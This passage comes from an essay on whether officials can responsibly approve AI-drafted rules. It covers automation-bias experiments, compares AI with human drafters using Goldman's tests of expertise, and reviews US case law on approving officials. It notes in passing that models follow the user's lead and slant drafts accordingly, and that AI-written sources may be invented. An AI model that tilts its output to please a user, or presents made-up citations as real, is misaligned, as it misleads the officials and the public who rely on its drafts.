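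Beck and colleagues also found that a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. This suggests modest rewards won't do much, but it doesn't refute the economic argument that approvers check more when they have more to lose from mistakes, since a small bonus for an online worker is very different from a lost election. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else Beck and colleagues measured. People sceptical of AI found more errors and were more accurate overall, so an agency might do well to include a sceptic among its reviewers.

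Warnings have worked less well. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people hard logic questions from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some received guidance instead of a direct answer. These aids reduced reliance on bad advice, but mostly reduced reliance on good advice too. The disclaimer was an exception on the logic questions, where it helped people tell good advice from bad, but it did not do so on the bean estimates.

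Participants in some conditions also gained more confidence when they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that the review was good. This is a problem for Oregon's form, which ends by asking whether the reviewer is comfortable taking the blame.

General warnings may change what people say about AI more than how they use it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which warning people in advance about AI as a source of information lowered their general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims on their reasoning. Telling ministers that chatbots make things up may not help them notice that a particular accident study is invented.

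Sources do more than explanations to reduce people's reliance on wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources, and also when its explanation contradicted itself. Even a lay reader can notice a contradiction, which fits the earlier finding that reviewers can check some parts of a draft without expertise. But if a model removed its inconsistencies and kept the wrong conclusion, reviewers would lose that clue.

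Asking reviewers questions before they judge a draft has produced confusing results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five workplace writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before the review, some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither. The group that identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but it was significantly better only than the "what if" group, not than the group without questions. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, its odds of a correct judgment were less than half those of the group without questions. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions questions, but their evidence doesn't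 establish that these work better than an ordinary review. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, even though the group that answered them accepted more faulty drafts than the assumptions group, so a government shouldn't choose a review procedure based on which one its staff prefer.

Two other proposals are less well tested. One is to delay the AI's advice so that people think before they see it. Tao and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which delays and similar obstacles made people more critical of AI suggestions, though Ghosh and colleagues note that people disliked the obstacles that worked best. The other is to have reviewers write down their own view first. Bo and colleagues required this of everyone, partly because they thought people who see the advice together with the question might rely on it too much. Since no group skipped the step,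 the experiment can't show how much it helps.

Before a policy draft arrives, officials could write a page giving their own view of what the rule should do, whom it will affect and which alternatives deserve attention. This might help most with omitted options, which a reader can't find in the text. A council member who had written "or we could wait six months" would notice that a draft never considers waiting. But this is a guess, because the output in these experiments contained errors rather than omissions.

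### Experts, novices and months of use

Experience helps reviewers, but much less than one might hope. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

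| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced readers did more than twice as well as beginners, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms. These radiologists could see the image and were trained to read it, so their errors are good evidence of automation bias rather than ignorance. The experiment exaggerated the danger in one way, because the researchers chose the suggestions and made nearly a third of the later ones wrong. A real product with that error rate would probably lose its users' trust.

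Training may better protect people's judgment when it covers working with AI as well as the subject matter. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets' judgment was less distorted than the public's, and their trust in the algorithm came closer to what its advice warranted. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, which could explain the difference. But the cadets were volunteers at a selective academy, and the public had done the experiment earlier, so Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have proved that training was the cause.

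Experts can also fail to make use of good AI output. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. If policy experts behave the same way, their review might remove some of a draft's best parts along with its mistakes.

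These experiments were all too short to show how months of using a tool affect experts. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own research, in which people who used systems that gave direct answers came to rely on them more over time. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, these people were less able to detect even obvious errors. That could be a problem for an agency whose model drafts well for a year and then fails on an unusual rule.

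Direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28% of examinations in the three months before the tool arrived and 22% in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. Elsewhere the evidence is thinner. According to *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, warnings that language models will weaken trainees' reasoning come from opinion pieces and surveys.

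Drafting policy differs from spotting growths because much of the skill is knowing what to ask and whom. An official may lose that skill slowly, with no falling detection rate to reveal the loss. Agencies could also lose expertise when people leave. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang report that a panel of practitioners in New Zealand described expert reviewers burning out. Tate and Yang warn that the junior staff who replace these reviewers may be readier to trust AI text and sign it off quickly.

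### From a single decision to a 200-page rule

Most of these experiments ask for one judgment at a time, about an applicant, a mammogram or a suggestion. A long rule requires hundreds of judgments, and one missed fault can affect everyone the rule covers. Suppose a rule contains five faults, each as hard to catch as those in Tao and colleagues' experiment, and catching one doesn't make the next easier to catch. A reviewer who rejects 59% of faults, as the students who wrote reasons did, would catch all five in about 7% of such drafts. At the other students' rate of 35%, that falls to about 0.5%.

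Real reviewers may also be less alert than people in experiments, where errors were common. Half of the students' suggestions were faulty, and so were three of Ghosh and colleagues' five tasks. An official who has read 30 sound drafts in a row has less reason to look hard at the next one. Long drafts also take longer to review. Tate and Yang describe staff who produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours reading and correcting. They say reviewers who can't keep up sometimes have to "let it go". According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), earlier research found that time pressure and complex tasks can both increase reliance on a machine.

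Other differences favour the officials. They can ask a colleague, send a draft back or take another week, while most participants in experiments work alone and finish within about an hour. Several offices may read the same rule, and each may catch something the others missed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites evidence that people show less automation bias when they have to answer to others for their decisions, as ministers and agency heads do. On balance, the experiments give a fair idea of what a lone reviewer misses in one sitting, but they are a poor guide to how much a well-run department would miss if it had a month.

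No published experiment appears to have tested officials who must approve a policy that AI drafted. A good one would recruit the people who do this work, including lawyers, economists and some of the senior officials who sign. Each would get a long draft rule on a subject their agency handles, with ten planted faults, two of each kind described earlier, from invented sources to omitted options. The researchers would tell half the officials that a model wrote the draft and the other half that colleagues did. Within each half, some would review the draft as usual, and others would first write their own page on what the rule should do and then give a reason for accepting or rejecting each main provision.

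All participants would have a week to review the draft and could phone anyone they liked. The researchers would count how many faults of each kind each participant found, how many sound provisions they wrongly attacked and how many hours they spent, and would record whether they were willing to sign. The researchers would repeat the test six months later, after the participants had used the drafting tool regularly, to see whether their performance had slipped.

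Such an experiment would take a lot of staff time. If 40% of officials normally find a particular fault, researchers would need about 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 60%. Four groups working for a week would use 2,000 working days, and the second round would double that. An agency could learn something with much less staff time by planting a few known faults in drafts already going through clearance and counting how many remain when the package reaches the Secretary's desk. Only one trusted official would know where the faults were, and that official would remove them after the count.

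## Whether relying on an AI drafter differs from relying on civil servants or lobbyists

Officials approved documents they couldn't judge long before language models existed. A Secretary may sign a rule on brake inspections because the department's engineers support it, and a legislator may vote for a bill that a trade association wrote. One objection is that if these approvals are legitimate, it is hard to see why the same approval becomes illegitimate when Gemini writes the text. On this view, the worry about AI drafting is really about relying on experts, which governments accepted long ago.

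### The long history of approving other people's drafts

The German sociologist Max Weber described this dependence in the early twentieth century. *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of his book *Economy and Society*, compares a political leader facing a trained official to "a dilettante facing the expert". He thought this was true whether the leader was a monarch, a president, a parliament or the people themselves. Officials could thwart even an absolute ruler. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber added that officials protect their advantage by keeping what they know secret.

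But Weber also described how rulers tried to limit their dependence on experts. They set up councils where several experts gave written opinions on each question, so that the experts checked one another. He thought a constitutional king often had more influence over his administration than an absolute monarch, because the king learned things from public criticism that his officials wouldn't tell him. So Weber supports the objection only in part, since dependence on experts and attempts to limit it are both old.

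State legislators in the United States often depend on outsiders to draft bills. In 2019, USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published an investigation of "model" bills, ready-made texts that companies, industry groups and think tanks offer to legislators. Over about eight years, legislators introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from these models, and more than 2,100 became law.

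To count copied bills, reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills and used software to search nearly a million bills, mostly from 2010 to October 2018, for shared strings of words, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *About this report*. They counted only close matches and estimated that another 10,000 bills copied a model less closely. They could not detect bills that borrowed an idea in new words. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* points out that identical wording doesn't always mean copying, and that model laws can be harmless, as with seat belts. The count probably understates the amount of copying, but it doesn't show how many of the copied laws are bad.

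The Center for Public Integrity and its partners interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills, and 20 either didn't know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the bill. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania state representative, had sponsored 72 copied bills, nearly all as a co-sponsor. Members there recruit co-sponsors with short memos that leave out the bill's text and its author. After reporters told him more, Murt said he would reconsider his support for two of the bills.

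Federal agencies pay contractors to help with rulemaking. Rachel Potter, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, found in Brookings' *How much of rulemaking is done by contractors?* that agencies spent an average of $26 million a year on contracts for regulatory analysis and $13 million a year on cost-benefit studies between 2001 and 2021. She thinks the real totals are much higher, because agencies can record such work under broader headings.

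For their *Final Report on Contractors in Rulemaking*, Dooling and Potter (2022) interviewed 45 officials, contractors and other experts and surveyed agencies. They found that contractors were essential to rulemaking at some agencies and kept away from it at others. They didn't choose their interviewees at random, so they give no estimate of how common the practice is. In a later article, *Regulatory Body Shops* (2024), they worry little about a contractor who sorts public comments or supplies a single scientific study, and much more about firms whose employees work inside an agency for long periods and function like its staff. In a Jotwell review of the article, Christopher Walker describes what they call a "doom loop", in which an agency uses contractors to cover a staff shortage, appears productive, and so never fixes the shortage. An agency could fall into the same loop with a language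 model.

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* that agencies should not outsource the reasons for a rule, whether to stakeholders, contractors or machines. In her view, people find the flaws in their reasons by writing them out, and a busy official who only edits someone else's draft tends to accept its framing. If she is right, the fact that lobbyists also write laws does not justify AI drafting.

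However, her position implies that much current practice is wrong, and understaffed agencies could not adopt it soon. A government that keeps using drafts from contractors and lobbyists needs to know whether its approvers have as good a reason to trust a language model as to trust those people.

### How a novice can decide whom to trust

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe without becoming an expert. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in experts necessarily blind. Goldman disagreed, arguing that a novice who can't follow an expert's reasons may still have evidence that the expert has good ones. He listed five kinds of evidence, which the table applies to three drafters.

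| Evidence | Civil servant | Lobbyist | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arguments | Colleagues can challenge them | Opponents can challenge them | It can argue either side fluently |
| Agreement of other experts | Useful, unless they share one source | Weak if allies repeat one text | Very weak if they use the same model |
| Credentials | Training and experience | Often the same, but in a client's service | Test scores, seldom for drafting policy |
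| Interests and biases | Career and department | A client, if the approver knows who it is | Hard to identify |
| Track record | Long, but rarely measured | Known to people who deal with them often | Easy to test, but may change with an update |

Goldman considered a novice who hears from two rival experts. An approver often has only one draft and nobody arguing against it, so most of this evidence is harder to get.

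### Arguments and fluency

A novice can't check most of the technical steps in an expert's argument, but Goldman thinks they can learn something by watching two experts debate. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. He gives much less weight to quick, smooth answers, since coaching can produce them.

A person's writing style is at least a rough guide to their expertise, because learning to write like an acoustic engineer usually takes years of acoustic engineering. But Relins and Birks point out that models are just as fluent when they are wrong. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus considers style and other ways in which people judge online sources, and concludes that they don't readily apply to chatbots. Showing the model's reasoning may make matters worse. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a 2026 paper, argues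 that visible reasoning can lead users to credit the model with superior understanding and defer to it.

Lobbyists are professionally fluent too, so fluency alone may not set an AI drafter apart. An approver can also ask a model to argue against its own draft and then respond to those arguments, and see which ones it can't answer. This is an easy way to get a version of the debate that Goldman describes, and few lobbyists would offer it. But it is less useful than a debate between people with different knowledge, because a fact that the model lacks will be missing from both sides.

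### Agreement and repeated errors

Goldman uses probability to explain when a second expert's agreement should count. Suppose a council wants to know whether a claim H is true, such as "this noise limit lets the neighbours sleep". Expert X believes H. How far this should raise the council's confidence depends on the ratio:

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

If expert Y then agrees, the council multiplies that ratio by a second one:

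P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

If Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio is 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. This can be true even if Y doesn't always copy X. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that the principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. There is room for exceptions, such as when Y chose to follow X after watching X succeed for years, because that choice is itself a reason to trust X.

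Still, the principle is a useful warning about both copied bills and AI. If 12 states pass a bill written by one organisation, a legislator in a thirteenth state shouldn't count them as 12 separate endorsements unless those states examined the bill for themselves. Similarly, if nine departments ask Gemini the same question and get the same answer, they should count those answers as roughly one opinion.

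Critics worry that one model's errors will recur in every office that uses it. Suppose 50 cities each write a noise ordinance, and each city's own drafter has a 10% chance of setting a bad limit. If their mistakes are independent, about five cities will get it wrong, and they can learn from the other 45. Suppose instead that all 50 use one model, which has a 10% chance of being wrong and gives every city the same limit. The expected number of bad ordinances is still five, but there is a 10% chance that all 50 are bad, in which case officials have no better ordinance among them to help them notice the mistake.

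Civil servants also err together, because they share data, training and superiors. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for a novice to detect. Shared error is therefore an old problem, although a popular model could spread it across more subjects and governments than any one profession does. No published study appears to compare how often models and officials repeat the same mistake across offices, so it is unclear how much worse the problem is with AI. The developer of a shared model can, however, correct a known error for every future user, though this won't fix ordinances that cities have already passed.

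### Credentials

Goldman regards a degree or licence as a form of agreement, in which established experts certify that someone has mastered their methods. A civil servant and a lobbyist may hold the same engineering degree, which shows that both are competent but not that both will be candid.

A model's test score tells an approver less than a person's exam result does. Someone who passes an engineering exam has probably also learned much of the subject that the exam didn't cover, but a model can do well on exam questions and badly on a closely related task. Magnus adds that a reliability figure for one chatbot doesn't apply to another, or even to the same one after an update, and that results vary with the topic and wording of the request.

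A model may still be a better source than the approver. *Epistemic Deference to AI*, a 2025 philosophy paper, treats authority as relative to the person relying on it, so a model could be an authority on noise for a council member but not for an acoustic engineer. But under the definition the paper favours, the source must actually be in a much better position to know than the person relying on it, so it isn't enough for the council member to believe that the model is.

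### Interests and slant

Goldman says that, other things being equal, a novice should prefer an expert with no reason to mislead over a rival who has one. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He also thinks experts' interests are often among the easier facts for a novice to find out.

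Some legislators don't find out whose interests are behind a bill they introduce. In 2017, Colorado state senator Jerry Sonnenberg introduced the Asbestos Transparency Act, a model bill that would have made people with an asbestos-related cancer seek money from a compensation trust before they could sue a company. Seeking that money can take months that many of them don't have. Sonnenberg told a hearing that he relied on "my experts" to explain the bill. One of them, the lawyer Mark Behrens, co-chaired a task force at the organisation that produced the bill and was a paid consultant to an arm of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Sonnenberg later told the Center for Public Integrity's partners that he hadn't known about the Chamber. Behrens said he has to be honest whoever he represents. Colorado's legislators rejected the bill that year and again in 2018.

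Contractors can have mixed interests too. Tetra Tech, the largest contractor in Potter's Brookings data, received $152 million, almost all from the Environmental Protection Agency. It also advertises services to help private clients comply with the agency's water rules. Potter raises this as a possible conflict of interest, not as evidence of wrongdoing.

Unlike a lobbyist, a model has no client list that an approver could check for signs of bias. Its slant may come from its training text or from choices by its developer, which companies seldom publish in full. It may also come from the official who wrote the prompt, since models tend to follow the user's lead, so the approver should ask to see the prompt.

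A model's slant is easier to measure than a person's. A researcher could request the same noise ordinance 500 times, telling the model in half the requests that the user works for a data centre company and in the other half that the user represents residents, and then compare the noise limits in the drafts. Nobody can run this experiment on a lobbyist. However, small councils are unlikely to run it on a model, and it detects only the slants that somebody thought to test for.

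### Track records and testing

Goldman thinks past success may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something the novice doesn't. Weber made a similar point about voters, who can judge an official's expertise only from their experience of the official's work.

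Neighbours will soon know if a noise limit has failed, but whether a brake rule prevented a derailment is much harder to tell. A civil servant with 20 years in a department has a reputation among colleagues, although agencies rarely count how many of her forecasts came true. Lobbyists build reputations too, and one who misleads a legislator may not get another meeting.

An agency could have much better evidence of a model's reliability than of a civil servant's or lobbyist's, because it can test the model on thousands of cases. It could ask 2,000 questions with known answers, such as whether a cited section is still in force or what an earlier rule cost, and count the errors within days. Lijo's calculation that an agency might need almost twelve years to audit enough real drafts doesn't apply to such a test, provided the questions resemble the agency's work.

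Testing a model this way means treating it partly as an instrument. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison between AI and experts and argue that AI may be both an instrument and an expert. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* uses the example of a calculator to show that people can properly defer to a technology if they know well enough what it can and can't do. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, likewise make demonstrated competence a condition of trust. They work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, so their employer gains if people trust AI, but the condition they set is demanding.

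Magnus's point about updates is a serious problem for testing, though an agency can reduce it by keeping one version of the model and repeating the test before switching to another. The agency also needs test questions whose answers weren't in the model's training text. And tests do little to reveal omitted options, because there is no list of right answers to check against.

### Whether it matters that nobody can punish a model

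A government can dismiss a civil servant, cancel a contract or stop taking a lobbyist's calls. It can also stop using a model, but that threat doesn't make the model draft more carefully. The threat may have some effect on the company that sells the model and the employee who prompts it, because both have something to lose.

Sanctions don't always make human drafters more honest. Walker's Jotwell review quotes the legal scholar Jon Michaels, who describes contractors as "anxious to be retained" and therefore inclined to adopt the political priorities of an agency's leaders. A contractor who fears losing the next contract may keep quiet about a flaw in a rule the minister favours.

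Human drafters can have personal reasons to raise a danger that nobody asked about. An engineer who certifies something unsafe may lose her licence, and a civil servant may have to explain a bad rule to an inquiry years later. A model may raise such a danger too, but the approver can't assume that the risk of personal consequences would prompt it to. Testing doesn't remove this difference, but an agency can partly make up for it by requiring a named person with relevant knowledge to answer for the draft.

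### One noise standard from three drafters

Suppose a city council with no engineer wants a night-time noise limit for data centres. A consultant, an industry group and a language model each send it the same draft, which limits average noise at the nearest home to 55 decibels in any hour.

An acoustic engineer might notice that a limit on the hourly average allows short periods of louder noise. A backup generator could run at 64 decibels for six minutes and still comply if the rest of the hour stayed at 40, because the average would be about 54. An increase of ten decibels sounds roughly twice as loud, so residents could wake up to a noise nearly twice as loud as the limit suggests.

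If the consultant is qualified and has no data centre clients, the council can infer that somebody with relevant training thinks the limit is reasonable. It can also ask cities she has advised how many complaints they get. Her advice is worth more if she measured the noise near the site, and much less if she sends every city the same page.

The industry group's proposal usefully suggests that its members can afford to comply, and the group is a good source on that question. Weber thought that businesses know their own field better than officials do because their miscalculations cost them money. But the group would probably support 55 decibels whether or not people could sleep, so its support is almost no evidence that they could. The council would learn more if the group volunteered a drawback of its own proposal.

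The council can infer from the model's draft alone that 55 decibels is a plausible limit for such an ordinance, perhaps because similar ordinances use it. It can't infer that the limit suits this city, especially if nobody gave the model any local measurements. If the council repeats the request ten times and the limits range from 45 to 60, it will know not to rely on any one of them. Ten identical answers would show only that the model is consistent. The council can also ask the model how a data centre might exploit the wording. If the answer includes the problem with hourly averages, anyone with a spreadsheet can confirm it.

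The agreement among all three drafts might reassure the council more than it should. Suppose the council initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the limit is adequate, and the consultant is three times as likely to recommend an adequate limit as an inadequate one. Her recommendation raises the chance to 75%. If the council gave the other two drafts the same weight and treated all three as independent, it would reach 96%. But the industry group is about as likely to recommend an inadequate limit as an adequate one, so its agreement adds almost nothing. If the model and the consultant took the number from the same widely used ordinance, the model's agreement adds nothing, and the council should stay near 75%. If the consultant copied the number without considering the site, even 75% is too high. The council would learn more from a week of night-time measurements near a similar data centre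 than from a fourth draft.

### How much of the objection survives

Officials approved drafts they couldn't judge long before AI, and doing so is not always wrong. Banning it would rule out most complex regulation, whoever drafts it. Nor is an AI drafter always less trustworthy than a human one. A legislator may have better reason to trust a model that has tested well on the task than a lobbyist whose client she doesn't know.

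But AI drafts don't automatically deserve the same trust as human ones, because an approver who reasonably trusts a human drafter usually relies on things outside the draft, such as professional licences, opponents at a hearing or a long working relationship. Even then, governments have reasons to add safeguards. ACUS's *Contractors in Rulemaking* (2022), a recommendation from the federal body that advises on agency procedure, says agencies should guard against contractors' conflicts of interest and generally disclose the role of contractors whose work is closely tied to policymaking, including those who help draft rules. An agency that wants to treat a model like a contractor should at least apply the same safeguards to it and test it on the kind of work it will do.

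The objection is weakest when it relies on bad human practice. Murt's 72 bills show that legislators already approve texts without knowing who wrote them, but that practice is a poor standard for deciding what else to allow. Easier drafting also gives officials more texts to approve and, as the economic model showed, can give them less reason to check each one.

The difference depends largely on whom the model replaces. A South Dakota legislator with no staff who uses a model instead of a lobbyist's draft may lose some expertise but avoid the lobbyist's slant, and she can question the model for as long as she likes. But if Kingsland's manager consults a model instead of the water superintendent, the city loses the knowledge of the only person who knew what the fee should be.

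## What the law asks of the official who approves

An official who approves a rule she doesn't understand usually breaks no law, as long as her agency's written reasons are sound. In the 1930s the US Supreme Court seemed to demand more of approving officials, but it soon made that demand very hard to enforce. British courts look more directly at what a minister knew, though they don't expect a minister to know much. Legislators in both countries may legally pass a statute they haven't read.

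### The Morgan cases

In 1933 Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Agriculture, set maximum fees for firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The firms sued, saying he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence and had relied on what his staff told him. In 1936 Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote for the Supreme Court that "the one who decides must hear." The Court held that, if the firms' account was true, they hadn't received the full hearing that the statute required.

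Chief Justice Hughes allowed an examiner to take the evidence and staff to analyse it, but Agriculture Secretary Wallace had to weigh it himself. Wallace later testified that he had dipped into the record, which ran to about 10,000 pages of testimony, and had read the firms' briefs. In 1938 the Court didn't fault him for reading only parts of the record, but it struck down his order because the firms had never had a fair chance to answer the government's case.

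As the dispute continued, the firms' lawyers questioned Wallace again about how he had studied the record and what his staff had told him. In 1941 Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the Court that Wallace should never have had to answer. Frankfurter reasoned that nobody may question a judge about how she reached a decision, and that courts owe administrators the same respect.

The 1941 ruling kept the duty to weigh the evidence, but it took away the obvious way to prove that an official had ignored that duty. Suppose Gemini writes a brake rule and the Secretary of Transportation signs it after reading only the title. A rail union that suspects this generally can't make the Secretary testify.

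Without Frankfurter's rule, every losing party could question the minister, and ministers would spend much of their time in court. The Supreme Court allowed two exceptions in 1971, in a case about a highway through a Memphis park. Judges may question officials after a strong showing of bad faith, or when the agency has left no formal findings to review. The exception for missing findings will rarely help anyone who challenges an AI-drafted rule, because a language model can produce findings for any decision in minutes.

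### The presumption that officials acted properly

Under the "presumption of regularity", courts also assume that officials did their duty unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. If the Secretary signed the rule, a judge will normally assume that the Secretary considered it.

This presumption is reasonable when half a dozen offices have read a draft before it reaches the Secretary, but not when an agency has set out to produce rules faster than its staff can read them. Judges have begun to doubt the presumption for other reasons. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and colleagues, 2026) documents conduct since January 2025 that has led courts to stop applying it to the administration. But a challenger still needs evidence about the particular rule, and an official who approves a rule without reading anything leaves very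 little evidence.

### Handing the decision to someone else

An agency head may normally let subordinates make decisions, but needs permission from Congress to let outsiders make them. In 2004 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit applied this rule to the Federal Communications Commission, which had let state regulators decide which parts of their networks local telephone companies had to lease to rivals. The court said that outsiders may supply facts and advice if the agency makes the final decision, but that an agency can't rubber-stamp an outsider's decision and call it advice.

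It is unclear whether a language model counts as an outsider for this purpose. A court might treat it as a tool, like a spreadsheet, because nobody can give legal authority to software. The decision in the closest case so far depended on the people who used the model.

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion, without defining the term. The answer was yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon found that nobody had told the agency's acting chair, Michael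 McDonald, about the use of ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare some of the grants, but DOGE refused and sent the termination notices with his signature typed at the bottom.

McMahon ruled that the terminations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She rejected the government's argument that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing, and held that ChatGPT's classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" (Ascher, 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*). She also noted that the government couldn't identify a single case in which a person had read one of ChatGPT's rationales, disagreed and acted differently, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026).

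So officials can't escape liability by blaming the model. But the case would have been much harder to win without the emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony that showed who had really decided. People who challenge a regulation usually get only the record the agency compiled. McDonald's situation was also extreme, because other people made the decision over his objections. Legally, an agency head who willingly signs a draft she doesn't understand has still made the decision herself.

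### Reasoned decision-making

Most challenges to federal rules target the agency's reasons. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under a 1983 Supreme Court test, an agency fails if it relies on factors Congress didn't intend, ignores an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence, or reaches a result too implausible to be a product of expertise. An agency must also respond to significant public comments.

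Judges consider only the reasons the agency gave when it acted. In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reviewed funding notices in which the health department required teenage pregnancy prevention programmes to teach "body literacy", roughly an understanding of how a healthy body works. At a hearing, the government's lawyer said that not all of the teaching had to cover this or abstinence. The judge thought that might be sensible, but he disregarded it because it came from the lawyer and not the department. By the same rule, an agency that publishes a weak AI-written explanation can't replace it with a better one after somebody sues.

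The notices also had faulty citations. According to a declaration submitted by the plaintiffs, two of the seven cited articles appeared to be invented and three had titles resembling those of articles in other journals. The judge called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he didn't find that the department had used AI. He temporarily blocked the new policy on 19 August 2026, mostly because its terms were vague, it went against the evidence and the department hadn't acknowledged how much it was changing. The false citations supported his decision, but he might well have reached it without them.

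These notices set conditions for grants and were not regulations. No lawsuit or ruling from 2026 appears to concern the validity of a regulation known to have been drafted by AI. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, has sued the government, but only to obtain records about its AI deregulation tools.

The consequences of losing such a case could also change. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*, the administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may cancel a rule for everyone. If the Court decides they may not, a railroad that defeats a badly reasoned rule might win relief only for itself, while the rule stays in force for others.

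Some experts think courts will distrust AI because nobody can see how it reaches its results. Lauren McFerran, who directs the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, told a panel covered by Government Executive that this could be a problem for a judge deciding whether an agency reasoned properly. The concern is strongest when the model's output serves as evidence, such as a count of how many commenters oppose a rule. It is weaker when the model only drafts an argument, because a judge can check the argument against the record. Judges can't directly observe an official's reasoning either, and since 1941 they have mostly declined to inquire into it.

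### An ozone standard from ChatGPT

In The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, Cary Coglianese, the University of Pennsylvania professor who praised software for sorting comments, imagines running the Environmental Protection Agency. He asks ChatGPT whether to tighten the national limit on ozone in the air and gets a confident recommendation to lower it from 70 parts per billion to 60. He then asks whether he could lawfully cite that answer as the sole basis for a new rule.

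An official could not lawfully set an ozone limit just by adopting ChatGPT's reasons for it. The Clean Air Act requires steps such as consulting an advisory committee. Even if it didn't, the agency would need a record showing that officials had reviewed the evidence on ozone and health, compared several possible limits (including the current one) and explained their choice. ChatGPT can offer plausible reasons because people have written so much about ozone, but officials would still need to compare what would happen at 60, 65 and 70 parts per billion.

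A model could also give a reason that the law forbids. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets these limits. If ChatGPT recommended 60 over 55 partly because industry could afford it, that reason would sound sensible to most people but would be illegal. The agency's lawyers would probably notice at once, but a new administrator might not.

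Coglianese would let agencies use AI in rulemaking for routine work of the kind they give to junior staff, such as editing documents and sifting comments. He also sees nothing inherently unlawful in relying on a well-tested tool for more important tasks, even to help make policy decisions. If tests show that a tool is better than people at a task, he thinks an agency that deliberately refuses to use it would almost certainly be acting arbitrarily.

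But an agency can run such tests only on tasks that repeat. It can check a comment-sorting tool against thousands of comments that people have already sorted, but it can't check ChatGPT's record on ozone limits this way, because it basically sets one national standard per pollutant. Coglianese concludes that officials could validate ChatGPT's answer only by doing much the same analysis of the rule's effects that they do now.

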